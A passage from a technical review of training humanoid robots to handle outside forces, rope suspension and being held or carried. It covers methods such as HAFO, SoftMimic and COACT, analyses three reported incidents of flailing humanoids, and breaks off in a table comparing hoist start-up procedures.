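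### Arms that give way

SoftMimic applies the spring idea to a humanoid's hands while the robot reproduces a recorded movement. The target position of a hand is

$$p_{\text{des}} = p_{\text{ref}} + \frac{F}{K_{\text{cmd}}}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the position in the recording, $F$ the outside force and $K_{\text{cmd}}$ the stiffness that the operator commands. A force of 20 newtons should move the hand by 50 cm at a stiffness of 40 newtons per metre, but by only 2 cm at 1,000.

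Margolis and colleagues derived these two limits from how accurately the robot can estimate force and position. They wanted hand positions accurate to 10 cm and forces accurate to 10 newtons. With 4 newtons of noise in the force estimate, a robot softer than 4/0.10 = 40 newtons per metre would miss the position target. With 1 cm of error in the position estimate, a robot stiffer than 10/0.01 = 1,000 newtons per metre would miss the force target.

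A robot can't move its hand half a metre without adjusting the rest of its body. Before training, a program therefore calculates whole-body poses that put the hand where it should be while keeping the feet in place and the robot balanced. If it finds no such pose for a force, it reduces or discards that force. The program turns one minute of recorded movement into 40 minutes of examples in about a minute of computing. During training, a spring whose other end moves applies the force to the hand, so a soft spring can imitate a loose hold and a stiff one a firm hold.

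Margolis and colleagues trained a second policy with exactly the same forces but rewarded it only for following the original recording. It behaved like a spring of roughly 500 newtons per metre, far stiffer than SoftMimic at its softest setting. This is the clearest evidence here that simulating the person is not enough, because the reward also affects whether a policy learns to give way or resist when pulled.

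Yielding made the movements less accurate even when nobody touched the robot. The average joint error rose from 5.2 to 11.1 degrees in a dance, but only from 6.1 to 6.4 degrees in walking.

GentleHumanoid extends the springs to both arms at once. The force on each of its six points is

$$f_{\text{interact}} = K_{\text{spring}}\,(x_{\text{anchor}} - x_{\text{cur}})$$

where $x_{\text{cur}}$ is the point's present position and $K_{\text{spring}}$ lies between 5 and 250. The anchor $x_{\text{anchor}}$ can be the place where contact began, as when the robot presses against someone's back. It can also come from a recorded human pose, as if a person were moving the robot's arm into that pose. Taking all the anchors from one pose makes the forces on the shoulder, elbow and hand fit together. The program chooses new points and anchors every 5 seconds. A separate setting, between 5 and 15 newtons,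 limits how hard the robot should push back.

The springs act in only one direction, so the force drops to zero once a point moves past its anchor. This suits a palm that pushes or guides, but a hand closed around a forearm would also hold the forearm back.

On a real G1, Lu and colleagues pushed the wrist with a force gauge until the arm moved. This took a peak of 24.6 newtons with a policy trained without outside forces, and 51.1 newtons with one trained to keep tracking under random hand forces of up to 30 newtons. GentleHumanoid, set to 10 newtons, gave way at around that force in different poses. Training with random forces alone may therefore make a robot harder to move, at least when the reward is for staying on target. The evidence is mixed, though. In a simulated hug, the policy trained with random forces pushed back at the hand with about 13 newtons, compared with more than 20 for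 the one trained without them.

### How much weight these forces could carry

Carrying a robot takes an upward force equal to its weight. The table compares this force with the largest upward force used in each method's training, assuming a mass of 35 kg for the G1 and 15 kg for the Go2.

| Method | Where the force acts | How long it lasts | Largest upward force | Share of the robot's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
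| FALCON, narrower range | Both hands | Not given | 100 N in total | 29% |
| FACET, steady force | Near the centre of mass | 1 to 4 s | 15 N | 10% |
| SoftMimic | One hand | 0.5 to 1 s at its peak | 140 N | 41% |
| GentleHumanoid | Shoulders, elbows and hands | Up to 5 s | 30 N in total | 9% |

FALCON's figure is an upper limit, and weak joints often reduce it. Its wider range allows stronger horizontal pulls but only 5 newtons of upward force per hand. SoftMimic comes closest to simulating someone carrying the robot, but it rejects any example in which a standing foot would have to move more than 5 cm. GentleHumanoid adds an opposing force to the torso whenever the total force gets too large, so its simulated people cannot take much of the robot's weight, even by pulling on all six points at once.

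These limits are sensible for hugging people, opening doors and pulling carts, but they mean that all four methods train policies for contact with people only while the robot stands on its own feet. HAFO, an experiment that trains a humanoid to hang from a rope, deals with the missing support more directly.

### A simulated partner who helps carry an object

A simulated person is more realistic when the forces they apply serve a goal. *COACT* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a G1 to carry objects with a person. The person helps carry the object, not the robot. The robot has to walk up to the object, grasp it, lift it with its partner, carry it, put it down and let go.

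Training started from 50 motion recordings of two people carrying boxes, buckets, desks and chairs. Xia and colleagues converted one person's movements into movements for the robot, using an optimizer that keeps the hands on the object's surface without letting them sink into it. They replaced the other person with a force on the object, at the average position of that person's hands:

$$F_{\text{corr}} = m\left(\omega_n^2\,\Delta p + 2\zeta\omega_n\,\Delta v\right)$$

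$$F_{\text{app}} = \mathcal{R}\left\{\mathrm{clip}_{75}\left(\mathrm{clip}_{15}(F_{\text{corr}}) + \alpha\, m g\,\hat{z}\right)\right\}$$

In the first line, $m$ is the object's mass, and $\Delta p$ and $\Delta v$ are the errors in position and velocity at the partner's end. The constants $\omega_n$ = 4 and $\zeta$ = 1 make the correction act like a spring and damper that settle without bouncing. The second line limits this correction to 15 newtons and adds an upward force that carries a share $\alpha$, between 40% and 60%, of the object's weight. It then limits the total to 75 newtons. $\mathcal{R}$ keeps the force from changing faster than 120 newtons per second and switches it on only when the person in the recording was touching the object.

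Suppose a 5 kg box is motionless and 5 cm too low at the partner's end. The partner's corrective force is 5 × 4² × 0.05 = 4 newtons. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the partner also carries half the weight, 24.5 newtons, for a total of 28.5 newtons. The limit on sudden changes means the partner needs at least a quarter of a second to build up this force from zero.

The policy never receives the partner's force as an input, so it has to infer what the partner is doing from the robot's joints and the object's position. Training used about 12 billion simulated steps, or seven and a half years of robot time, which is nearly 50 times as many as FACET used. The simulated partner is only a short formula, so most of those steps must be due to the difficulty of the carrying task.

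The policy completed 83.86% of simulated attempts on the recorded sequences. Success required lifting the object high enough, placing it within 10 cm of its target and releasing it. When Xia and colleagues moved the objects' starting positions by 20 cm and turned the objects by 45 degrees, the success rate fell to 46.78%. The table compares these results with those of two earlier partner models, which Xia and colleagues adapted to the same task, and those of a robot working alone.

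| Partner in simulation | Recorded starting positions | Shifted starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| COACT's partner | 83.86% | 46.78% |
| Partner based on COLA | 73.52% | 37.29% |
| Partner based on PAINT | 73.85% | 28.48% |
| None | 56.37% | 6.01% |

The last row is less informative than it looks because Xia and colleagues removed the partner from testing as well as training, so the robot had to carry the whole load alone. The differences in results between the three partner models are better evidence that the details of a simulated partner matter, because the robot carried a similar share of the load with each.

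The policy also worked with partners outside its training range. When Xia and colleagues set the partner's share of the weight at values from 20% to 80%, the success rate stayed within ten percentage points of its best value. The robot carried less as the partner carried more, although it was not given the partner's share.

Xia and colleagues then replaced the simulated partner with three real people. The same policy succeeded in 92 of 120 trials (77%). The trials covered seven objects and 12 carrying sequences, and the policy succeeded in 6 to 9 of the 10 trials for each sequence. This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to work with people by training with a simulated partner that has no body or hands and reacts only through the object.

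The human partners made this easier by following their part in the recorded movement, and external trackers measured where the robot and object were. The published results are not broken down by person, so they don't show how much success depended on the partner's skill. A partner who changed direction, stumbled or let go early would be a harder test.

Carrying the robot differs from the task in COACT, where the robot supports its own weight throughout and can let go of the object. A developer could apply the same formula to the robot's torso, with the robot's mass in place of the object's and $\alpha$ close to 1. The force would then have to reach about 343 newtons, well above the present limit of 75. The developer would also need a planned path for the robot's body and a reward that defines how the robot should behave while someone else moves it.

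### Simulating the whole person

Ban and colleagues went further and simulated a complete human body that moves by itself. In their work, a wheeled robot with two arms either helps a person stand up from a chair or lifts them and moves them elsewhere. The robot supports the person instead of being carried, but the method for varying the simulated people could be useful in both cases.

The simulated person learns by trial and error, as a robot does. Part of its reward comes from a second network that scores how closely its movements resemble recordings of real people. Each task had only 12 recordings, from six participants. In the recordings of standing up, a second person took the robot's place and held two sticks as its arms.

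Four random numbers, given as an extra input, give each simulated person a different style of moving. The reward is higher for movements from which another network can infer those numbers, so different numbers have to produce visibly different behavior. This tripled the variation in joint angles compared with a version trained only on the recordings, without making the movements less realistic by Ban and colleagues' measure.

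The person's body and surroundings also varied. In the examples collected for the robot, the people had either full strength or a quarter of it, and were either full size or 12% smaller. While the simulated person was learning, the starting positions varied by 10 cm, the directions and joint angles by 10 degrees, and the chair's height between 40 and 51 cm. Similar variation could produce strong and weak carriers, people of different heights, and people who grab a robot from different sides.

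In simulation, the robot helped people stand up in 95.7% of trials and completed the lift and transfer in 74.0%. Training with both strong and weak people worked slightly better than training with only strong people (90.3%) or only weak people (94.0%), but the differences are small compared with the variation between groups of trials.

The policy did not transfer to the real robot without changes. In a test with a manikin, the arms often stopped too low to help someone stand. After Ban and colleagues trained the policy further on five real demonstrations, just over six minutes of data, it helped one able-bodied participant stand up. This is encouraging, but a test with one participant provides little evidence of how well a simulated population represents real people.

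A more basic problem for training robots to be carried is that the simulated person also learned from a limited range of behavior, because its training robot followed scripted movements. Ban and colleagues did not design it to respond to arbitrary robot behavior. They discard failed interactions when collecting examples and count them as failures in testing. If a humanoid started thrashing in someone's arms, that would be a failed interaction. To simulate it properly, a developer would need simulated people that have learned to hold on to a struggling robot, step back or let go, and recordings of people doing this are the hardest to collect safely.

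## An experiment in training a humanoid to hang from a rope

In *HAFO*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a simple model of a rope to the training of a Unitree G1 humanoid. They want humanoids to work high above the ground, held by ropes, and they describe HAFO as the first walking controller that can start safely and work stably while the robot hangs.

### A virtual rope on the pelvis

The training has no simulated rope. A virtual spring and damper pull the robot's pelvis toward a point in space:

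$$m\,\ddot{x} = K_p\,(x_{\text{des}} - x) + K_d\,(\dot{x}_{\text{des}} - \dot{x}) + f_{\text{ext}}$$

This is FACET's equation, but the spring and damper terms now represent the pull of the rope. $m$ is the robot's mass, $x$ is the position of the pelvis, and $x_{\text{des}}$ is the point the spring pulls the pelvis toward. The last term, $f_{\text{ext}}$, presumably covers all other forces, such as gravity and the push of the ground.

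The program sets how hard the spring pulls by moving the point $x_{\text{des}}$. Dong and colleagues don't publish the stiffness $K_p$, so suppose it is 2,000 newtons per metre and the robot weighs 343 newtons. When the point is 5 cm above the pelvis, the spring carries 100 newtons and the legs carry the other 243. At 17 cm the spring carries the whole weight, and above that the feet leave the ground. The program can therefore move gradually from a slack rope to full suspension, which none of the four force-training methods in the previous section can do.

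The damper stops the robot from bouncing. A 35 kg robot would bounce about 1.2 times a second on this spring alone. Dong and colleagues compared versions with and without the damper and saw pronounced oscillations without it.

Training starts with weak pulls and strengthens them over time. The program also randomizes where the force acts, the cycle in which it comes and goes, and when it drops out. If the pull drops out while the robot is hanging, the robot practices landing.

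If the spring is equally stiff in every direction, it pulls the pelvis back with 200 newtons when the robot drifts 10 cm sideways, whereas a real rope 2 metres long would pull back with only about 17 newtons. The robot would therefore swing once every 2.8 seconds on the rope, compared with every 0.8 seconds on the spring. In the equation as written, the spring also pushes the pelvis down if it rises above the point, whereas a rope would go slack. The policy still worked on a real rope, perhaps because the pulls in training varied so much.

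### Separate policies for legs and arms

One policy controls the 15 joints of the legs and waist and follows walking commands. Another controls the 14 arm joints and follows recorded human movements from AMASS. Both receive the whole body's joint readings, rotation rate and tilt, so the legs can adjust to what the arms are doing.

The policies train together, and the moving arms disturb the robot's balance. To make this easier at first, the program scales down the arm movements:

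$$q_{\text{curr}} = q_0 + \alpha\,(q_{\text{tar}} - q_0)$$

where $q_0$ is a joint's present angle, $q_{\text{tar}}$ its angle in the recording, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1. If an elbow is at 0.2 radians and the recording has it at 1.0, an $\alpha$ of 0.25 gives a target of 0.4. The program also applies random forces to the hands, as Zhang and colleagues did in FALCON.

Neither policy receives the force of the rope as an input. The critic networks receive it, along with the forces on the hands and the body's true velocity, which makes their estimates of future reward more accurate. The critics run only during training, so the real robot needs no force sensor. Its policies have to infer from proprioception that it is hanging.

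### A reward for hanging still

Dong and colleagues also had to decide what a hanging robot should do. They chose to have it keep its legs still while its arms continue their task. Whenever the spring pulls, the program turns off the reward terms for walking speed and body height. It turns on penalties for high torques, fast joint movements and abrupt changes in the commands, and a reward for keeping the legs near their normal standing pose:

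$$r_{\text{still}} = 3\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert q_{\text{lower}} - q_{\text{default}}\rVert^2}{0.25}\right)$$

This reward is 3 when the legs match the standing pose exactly and 1.1 when the combined difference is half a radian.

Dong and colleagues write that the policy switches between walking and hanging "spontaneously". The policy has no programmed rule for detecting the rope, but the reward contains an explicit switch, so the developers chose both behaviours in advance. The switch does not depend on how hard the spring pulls, so the robot earns nothing for following a walking command even if the pull is slight and it is still on its feet. This might teach the robot to stop at any tug on its body, which would be sensible on a rope but unhelpful when a person is trying to lead it.

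### The simulated suspension test

Dong and colleagues trained the policies in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and tested them in another, MuJoCo. In the suspension test, they lifted and lowered the simulated robot while its arms followed set movements. They compared HAFO with two reduced versions of it and two baselines based on earlier work. The open-loop baseline sends the commanded arm angles straight to the joint controllers, without a learned arm policy. The fixed-arm baseline uses a leg policy trained to walk with the arms held in place.

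| Controller | Change between successive actions | Upper-body tracking error (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| HAFO | 0.38 ± 0.16 | 0.20 ± 0.04 |
| HAFO without the arm policy | 1.60 ± 0.49 | 0.27 ± 0.24 |
| HAFO without force training | 4.52 ± 1.77 | 1.16 ± 0.66 |
| Open-loop baseline | 2.49 ± 2.38 | 0.27 ± 0.11 |
| Fixed-arm baseline | 5.66 ± 4.50 | 0.29 ± 0.15 |

Lower numbers are better in both columns. The paper's text swaps HAFO's two results, but the order in the table fits the measurements on the real robot.

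Without force training, the commands changed 12 times as much from one step to the next. This difference probably exaggerates the benefit of practising suspension, because the penalty for abrupt commands applies only while the spring pulls. A version trained without the spring may never have received that penalty. A fairer test would have applied the penalty in both versions.

The arm errors are better evidence, because the reward for following the arm movements applies with or without the spring. When the robot was hanging, its arms were off by an average of 66 degrees without force training, compared with 11 degrees for HAFO. The open-loop baseline, which has no arm policy, was off by only about 15 degrees, so an arm policy that had never trained for hanging was much worse than none.

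The baselines' commands varied widely. One standard deviation below the open-loop baseline's average is 0.11, which is smoother than HAFO's average, so the robot probably hung quietly some of the time under this baseline. This would be expected if behaviour in conditions not sampled in training is partly luck. Dong and colleagues don't report the number of trials, or whether the spread is between trials or within a single trial, so the differences can't be tested statistically.

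In a separate walking test, the open-loop baseline performed about as well as HAFO under a light load. With 10 newtons on each hand, its velocity error was 0.32 and HAFO's was 0.33. At 50 newtons, its error rose to 1.52, while HAFO's rose to 0.53. The fixed-arm baseline is a less useful comparison because it failed the walking test at both 30 and 50 newtons. Its leg policy had also not trained with moving arms, so the suspension test introduced two new conditions at once.

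### Starting, working and landing on a real rope

Operators normally put a robot's feet on the ground before they start its policy. Dong and colleagues instead started HAFO on a real G1 hanging from a rope, and the robot quickly settled. The change between actions averaged 0.19, and the arm error averaged 0.13 radians. A policy can therefore learn to start in the air, at least on this robot.

They then tested a full sequence in which they lifted the robot off the ground, controlled its arms remotely while it hung, and lowered it until it stood on both feet. While the robot worked in the air, the change between actions averaged 0.43 and the arm error averaged 0.21 radians, close to the simulated results. They also had the robot clean windows while hanging from ropes, and lifted it onto a raised platform, where it started walking again.

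HAFO was the only controller to complete the full sequence. Dong and colleagues don't report how many times they tried each controller or at which stage the others failed. They explain that the baseline reacted to the rope's normal swinging as if the robot were losing its balance, and that its emergency movements caused violent oscillations.

A rough calculation makes this explanation plausible. If a robot on a 2-metre rope swings 10 degrees to either side and tilts with the rope, it turns at up to 0.39 radians per second. Suppose a standing robot with its centre of mass 0.7 metres up tips over its feet at the same rate. Its centre of mass moves at 0.27 metres per second, and to stop it, the robot has to shift its support by about

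$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{g/h}} = \frac{0.27}{\sqrt{9.81/0.7}} \approx 0.07\ \text{m}$$

where $v$ is that speed, $g$ is gravity and $h$ is the height of the centre of mass. A sideways shift of 7 cm may well take a step. In the air, though, the foot lands on nothing, and swinging the leg turns the torso the other way. This changes the tilt readings, the policy reacts again, and the movements can build up.

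Dong and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They could have done so by training a decoder on the baseline policy's internal signals, as Lee and colleagues did with their four-legged robot, if the policy has enough memory for those signals to be informative.

### How the baselines' randomization compares

The baselines would be weak evidence about ordinary randomization if they had trained with unusually narrow ranges. For the open-loop baseline, Dong and colleagues cite *HOMIE* (2025), which trains a humanoid's legs to walk and squat while a person controls its arms. For the fixed-arm baseline, they cite *Unleashing Humanoid Reaching Potential via Real-world-Ready Skill Space* (2025), which combines separately trained skills such as walking and reaching. The table compares the published settings.

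| | HAFO | Work cited for the open-loop baseline | Work cited for the fixed-arm baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.25 to 1.25 | 0.1 to 2.0 | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Added torso mass | -1 to 3 kg | -5 to 10 kg | -1 to 5 kg |
| Centre-of-mass offset | ±0.01 cm | ±10 cm | ±10 cm |
| Link mass | × 0.9 to 1.2 | × 0.8 to 1.2 | Not listed |
| Controller gains | × 0.9 to 1.1 | × 0.9 to 1.1 | Not listed |
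| Delay | 0 to 20 ms | Not listed | 5 to 45 ms |
| Pushes | Frequent, size not listed | Up to 0.5 m/s every 4 s | Up to 1.0 m/s every 10 s |
| Rope or lifting | Virtual spring | Not listed | Not listed |

HAFO's centre-of-mass offset is a tenth of a millimetre as printed, which is almost certainly a mistake in the unit.

Dong and colleagues don't say whether they tested the published policies or trained their own versions. If they used the published ones, most of the open-loop baseline's randomization ranges were wider than HAFO's, and the fixed-arm baseline's were roughly comparable. If they trained their own, they probably used HAFO's settings. Either way, narrow ranges for friction or mass probably don't explain why the baselines failed.

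The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that ordinary randomization did not prepare these policies for hanging. HOMIE's training removes at most 5 kg from the robot's torso, about a seventh of the weight a rope has to carry.

It is harder to tell which part of HAFO made the difference, because Dong and colleagues added the rope and the reward for hanging still together. Margolis and colleagues changed only the reward; a similar test here could change only the rope, by training a policy with the virtual rope and the usual walking reward. That policy might learn to run in the air, since kicking would carry little penalty.

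### From a rope to people's hands

All of the measurements come from one research group, and those of suspension were all made on robots hanging from ropes. Dong and colleagues also published a video, captioned "Carrying robot up high steps", as part of a test of human-robot interaction. The video is encouraging, but they give no measurements for it.

A robot can receive smooth commands and still press hard on the person carrying it. Suppose the carrier's arm blocks a leg 0.3 radians short of its target, and the joint has a gain of 100 newton metres per radian. The motor then produces 30 newton metres, which is 60 newtons against an arm half a metre from the hip. If the target stays constant, the change between actions is zero, so the robot gets a perfect smoothness score while pressing on the person. A developer would also have to measure contact forces to judge whether the robot is safe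 to carry.

HAFO's reward might make this pressure more likely. It favours a standing pose for the legs, but people carrying a robot may need to bend its knees or fold its legs to get through a door. The penalty for high torques discourages strong resistance, and without a test it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

Dong and colleagues also did not test the robot with several people gripping its arms and legs at once. A robot on a rope swings from a single support with its limbs free. Two people carrying it can hold it rigidly, tilt it onto its back or pull in different directions, and their hands block some of its joints. Under the same policy, a robot could hang quietly from a rope but struggle when held this way.

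For larger robots, the evidence comes only from simulation, where HAFO also kept a hanging Unitree H1-2 stable with small changes to the settings. The H1-2 is 1.78 metres tall and weighs 70 kg, twice as much as the G1, so a kick from a real one could do more harm.

### Later work

As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a repeat of the suspension test. Several papers cite HAFO but study other tasks, such as pushing carts (*ForPC*, 2026) and using force to command a humanoid (*Ctrl-F*, 2026). *HULK* (2026) trains a humanoid to resist forces on its wrists lasting 3 to 5 seconds, but the upward force on each wrist is at most 5 newtons. It also generates 130,000 whole-body grasps of objects in advance.

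In *CompliantWBC*, Do (2026) trained a heavy humanoid to yield to forces at many points on its body, including the legs. This is the closest work to simulating people gripping a robot's limbs. Combining such forces with HAFO's full suspension would come closer to simulating a robot held by several people.

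## Incidents with suspended and restrained humanoids

Most evidence from outside the laboratory about suspended or restrained humanoids comes from online videos. Three incidents, in May 2025, July 2025 and March 2026, drew wide press coverage. Nobody appears to have published training settings, joint logs or a formal investigation for any of them, so the explanations are based on the footage and on what the people involved told reporters.

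### The crane incident in China, May 2025

By early May 2025, a video was circulating of a humanoid flailing its arms and legs next to two men in what looks like a factory. Ngo (2025) identified the robot as a Unitree H1, which is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kg, in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* TechSpot describes the video as undated, and heise's *Malfunction* reports that the factory is unknown.

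The robot was attached to a crane, but its feet may have been on the floor for part of the clip, because TechSpot describes it as walking forward while it flailed. It knocked over equipment and the men had to dodge its arms, but nobody was hurt. Boing Boing (2025) reports that one of the men pulled the crane back and that the robot stopped moving once it hung in the air. According to heise, the same man also switched the robot off, so the lift may not have stopped it. If the lift did stop it, hanging is unlikely to have caused the flailing.

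Unitree had not explained the incident when TechSpot and New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* covered it, and no later statement from the company has turned up. The published explanations are therefore all outside interpretations, including those from Fox News and OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents.

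| Source | Explanation | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| New Atlas | A tether on the head upset the robot's balance, or a program did not run as expected | Both offered as possibilities |
| Ngo | Coding error | "May have", citing preliminary reports |
| heise | Error in the code | "Probably", with no source |
| OECD | Fault in an "auto-correction system" | Stated as fact, with no named investigator |
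| Fox News | The tether made the robot correct its balance ever more violently | Stated as fact, citing unnamed experts and "investigators" |

Fox News is probably not an independent source for the tether explanation. New Atlas gives the robot's joint torque as 365 pound-feet, or 360 newton metres, but 360 newton metres is about 266 pound-feet. Fox News also gives the figure of 365. It probably drew on New Atlas or a source they shared, and a guess probably came to be reported as a finding.

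The tether explanation is physically reasonable. Suppose the cable pulls on the head with 150 newtons, about a third of the robot's weight, and leans 20 degrees from vertical. To stand upright without moving, the robot would have to shift the point where the floor supports it by

$$\Delta x = \frac{T\sin\alpha \cdot h}{mg - T\cos\alpha} = \frac{150 \times 0.34 \times 1.7}{461 - 141} \approx 0.27\ \text{m}$$

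where $T$ is the pull of the cable, $\alpha$ its angle, $h$ the height of the head and $mg$ the robot's weight. An ankle can't shift the support that far within a foot of normal length, so the robot has to lean against the cable or take a step.

However, a step toward the crane would slacken the cable and end the problem. For the corrections to grow as Fox News describes, the robot would have to overshoot or keep walking away from the crane. A joint log could show whether the flailing began when the cable tightened. It is also unclear whether the H1 was running a trained policy or a conventional balance controller.

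### The REK incident, July 2025

The people who were running the robot at REK have explained the incident there. Cix Liv posted the video on X on July 19, 2025, but the recording date isn't public. Futurism describes a humanoid hanging from a crane and flailing its arms and legs until the crane collapsed. Dynamic Business reports that the robot also knocked over equipment and sent boxes flying. Liv later said that the robot, nicknamed DeREK, could still walk.

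Dynamic Business and OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) identify DeREK as an H1, while Futurism identified it as a G1. The H1 is more likely, since most reports agree on it, but eWeek's *Robot Fight Club Powered By VR Will 'Be The Next UFC'* (2025) lists REK's heaviest Unitree robots at 90 kg, nearly twice the published weight of an H1. Reports also disagree on the location. Vance (2025), in *Inside San Francisco's Robot Fight Club*, places REK in a San Francisco warehouse, whereas Fox News placed the scene in a Chinese factory, apparently confusing it with the video from May.

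Liv said this happened because "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A full-body policy presumably controls the arms as well as the legs, which would fit the thrashing of all four limbs. Liv's account is better evidence than anything published about the May incident, because the team could know which program was running and where the robot's feet were. Liv also blamed the team's mistake, not the manufacturer.

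Ngo reports that nobody had independently verified the clip and that some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. Liv had asked people to make it go viral to help pay for repairs. In the video, Liv asks what the others had run, so the explanation may rest partly on what colleagues said afterwards.

Liv gave Vance a little more detail in an August interview. According to Futurism's summary, the robot thrashed because it could not "depend on its usual stability mechanisms" with its feet off the ground. eWeek, which quotes the same interview, writes that DeREK "lost his stability sensors". This is probably a loose paraphrase, though taken literally it would suggest a hardware fault. A robot's tilt and rotation sensors keep working in the air, but the floor no longer pushes on its feet, and it needs that force to correct its balance.

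Dong and colleagues' suspension test makes Liv's account more plausible, but it used different policies, and one that had no suspension training seems to have hung quietly some of the time. Liv's explanation doesn't establish that every such policy thrashes in the air, or what in DeREK's training made its policy thrash. If that training included jumps or kicks, for example, the policy would have had some experience with unloaded feet.

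Humanoids are also routinely hung from frames. heise describes this as a common way to test movements without letting the robot fall, and Futurism reported that REK's four robots hung from frames while waiting to be used. A policy that never trained in the air can therefore end up running there if someone starts it before the robot is lowered to the ground.

### The Cupertino restaurant incident, reported in March 2026

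A dancing humanoid was on its feet when staff took hold of it at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. Dunne, in *Viral clip shows robot smashing dishes, busting a move afterward*, says the robot was probably an AgiBot Lingxi X2, without official confirmation. Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*, wrote on March 18 that the incident had happened a few weeks earlier. Dunne dates it to the Tuesday of the week it was covered, but that may be when the video spread.

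KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* gives the fullest description of the two-minute video. The robot swings its arms, kicks its legs and moves too close to a table, where its hands send chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee tries to pull it away, and two more join in. The robot keeps marching in place while all three hold it. Staff eventually deactivate it, and it freezes mid-dance.

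Ngo adds that the three employees repeatedly had to duck the robot's arms. According to TechSpot, one of them held the robot while using a phone, apparently to find the controls in its app. Landymore writes in *Restaurant Re-Deploys Robot After Dishware-Smashing Freakout* that the struggle lasted several minutes, but the whole video is only about two minutes long.

An employee told The Mercury News that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space", a quotation that The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* repeats. ABC7's *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) reports that employees blamed human error and that a colleague had accidentally started the energetic routine.

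In a statement to NBC, quoted by SFist (2026), Haidilao said that the robot was part of a pilot, that staff had brought it closer to a table at a guest's request, and that "the limited space affected its movement". The statement did not mention a wrong button. TechSpot reports that the company also denied that the robot had malfunctioned. Boran, in *The robot didn't go rogue*, adds that the company described the robot as being in "celebration mode".

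These accounts are compatible. The employee explained which dance was running, and the company explained why the robot was so close to the table. But the employee blamed a mistake by staff, while the company pointed to a guest's request. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* combines the two into a single explanation. Neither account explains why the robot was so hard to stop.

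Much of the press used stronger language. Dunne wrote that the robot "suddenly malfunctioned", and the AI-generated entry OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* treats the need to restrain it as a sign of malfunction or failed control. eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026) describes the robot as veering off script, but also says it continued its routine while employees tried to regain control. The video fits the description of a continued routine better. A robot that keeps doing the dance someone selected, even in a bad place, is following its command. KTVU was more careful than most and left open whether a software fault had played a part.

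The employees' account is the most specific, and nothing in the descriptions of the footage contradicts it. But it comes from an unnamed person and concerns the start of the dance, not the robot's response to three people holding it. The marching may have been part of the dance, or the robot may have been stepping to keep its balance as people pulled on it. A log of the commanded and actual joint angles could be used to determine which happened.

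### Why training with pushes might produce resistance to restraint

If the Cupertino robot was stepping to keep its balance, it may have been doing what its training rewarded. A policy trained to recover from pushes may respond to a person's hold as if it were another push and work against it. No published experiment seems to have tested this hypothesis directly, and how the Cupertino robot was trained is unknown.

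A steady pull initially moves a robot in much the same way as a push. If someone pulls a 35 kg robot with 60 newtons and it doesn't resist, its speed after 0.3 seconds is

$$v = \frac{F\,t}{m} = \frac{60 \times 0.3}{35} \approx 0.5\ \text{m/s}$$

which is a common maximum for pushes in training. A policy that relies on proprioception gets similar readings in both cases, so it will probably respond in a similar way, by stepping and pressing against the floor to stop the motion. But the pull outlasts the correction, so the policy keeps correcting. To the person holding it, the robot seems to be struggling.

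How the robot resists should depend on the reward used in training. A walking policy with a commanded speed of zero earns reward for standing still but not for returning to its old place, so people could probably lead it away slowly while it resisted the motion. A motion-tracking policy, the more natural choice for a dance, earns reward for returning its limbs to the recorded pose, so it should push back harder the further people move them. Ending training episodes when the robot strays too far from the recording would strengthen this tendency.

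Friction limits how much horizontal pull a robot can resist before it slides. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, the feet of a 35 kg robot, which weighs 343 newtons, begin to slide at a pull of about 0.6 × 343 = 206 newtons, and three adults can pull harder than that. If the restaurant's robot was of similar weight, the employees probably struggled more because of its swinging arms, and because they had to search a phone at the same time, than because of its footing.

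Earlier experiments partly support the hypothesis. Lu and colleagues trained a G1 with random hand forces that lasted longer than an ordinary push. This training made the robot harder to move by the wrist but gentler in a simulated hug. Margolis and colleagues compared two rewards while keeping the forces the same, and their results suggest that the reward may matter more than the pushes.

A robot could also resist restraint without having been trained with pushes, because its joint controllers apply force against anything that holds a joint away from its target. A dance routine keeps moving those targets, so the arms would keep pulling in new directions regardless of how the policy had learned to balance.

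The Cupertino video alone therefore doesn't show that the robot failed because its training lacked a condition. The robot may never have been held during training, but its response could still be ordinary disturbance rejection, applied in a situation where it is wrong. If so, training with stronger pushes in response to the incident could make the robot even harder to hold.

To test this directly, a developer could train two policies with the same reward and joint gains, one with pushes and one without. The developer could then measure how hard each policy pulls, first with the simulated torso held by a spring and later with a real robot held by a force gauge. If both pull equally hard, the pushes are not the cause, and the reward and joint gains are the next things to check.

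## Checking coverage and keeping robots out of untrained conditions

Instead of training a policy for being lifted or held, a developer can try to make sure that it never runs in those conditions. If the policy always stops before anyone lifts the robot, it doesn't need to be trained for being in the air. Each condition added to training takes computing time, can make the policy more cautious, and requires someone to decide what the robot should do in it.

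To keep the policy out of a condition it wasn't trained for, the developer relies on a procedure, hardware that makes the condition impossible, or a detector that switches the policy off. A detector also needs a fallback behaviour that takes over without hurting anyone.

### Starting a humanoid on a hoist

The usual start-up procedure keeps the policy off until the robot's feet are on the ground. The table compares three versions of this procedure, from the *Unitree H1 User Manual* by MYBOTSHOP (Unitree's German distributor), AgiBot's *Custom Motion Control Development and Deployment Guide*, and Fourier's *Deploy to Real Robot*.

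| Step | MYBOTSHOP, H1 | AgiBot, A2 | Fourier, GR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot hangs | Power on, then damping mode | Joints held weakly in position | Neutral hanging position |
| 2. Set the posture | "Ready mode" spreads the feet and puts the arms at the sides | Joints held more firmly | Joints move to a fixed standing pose |
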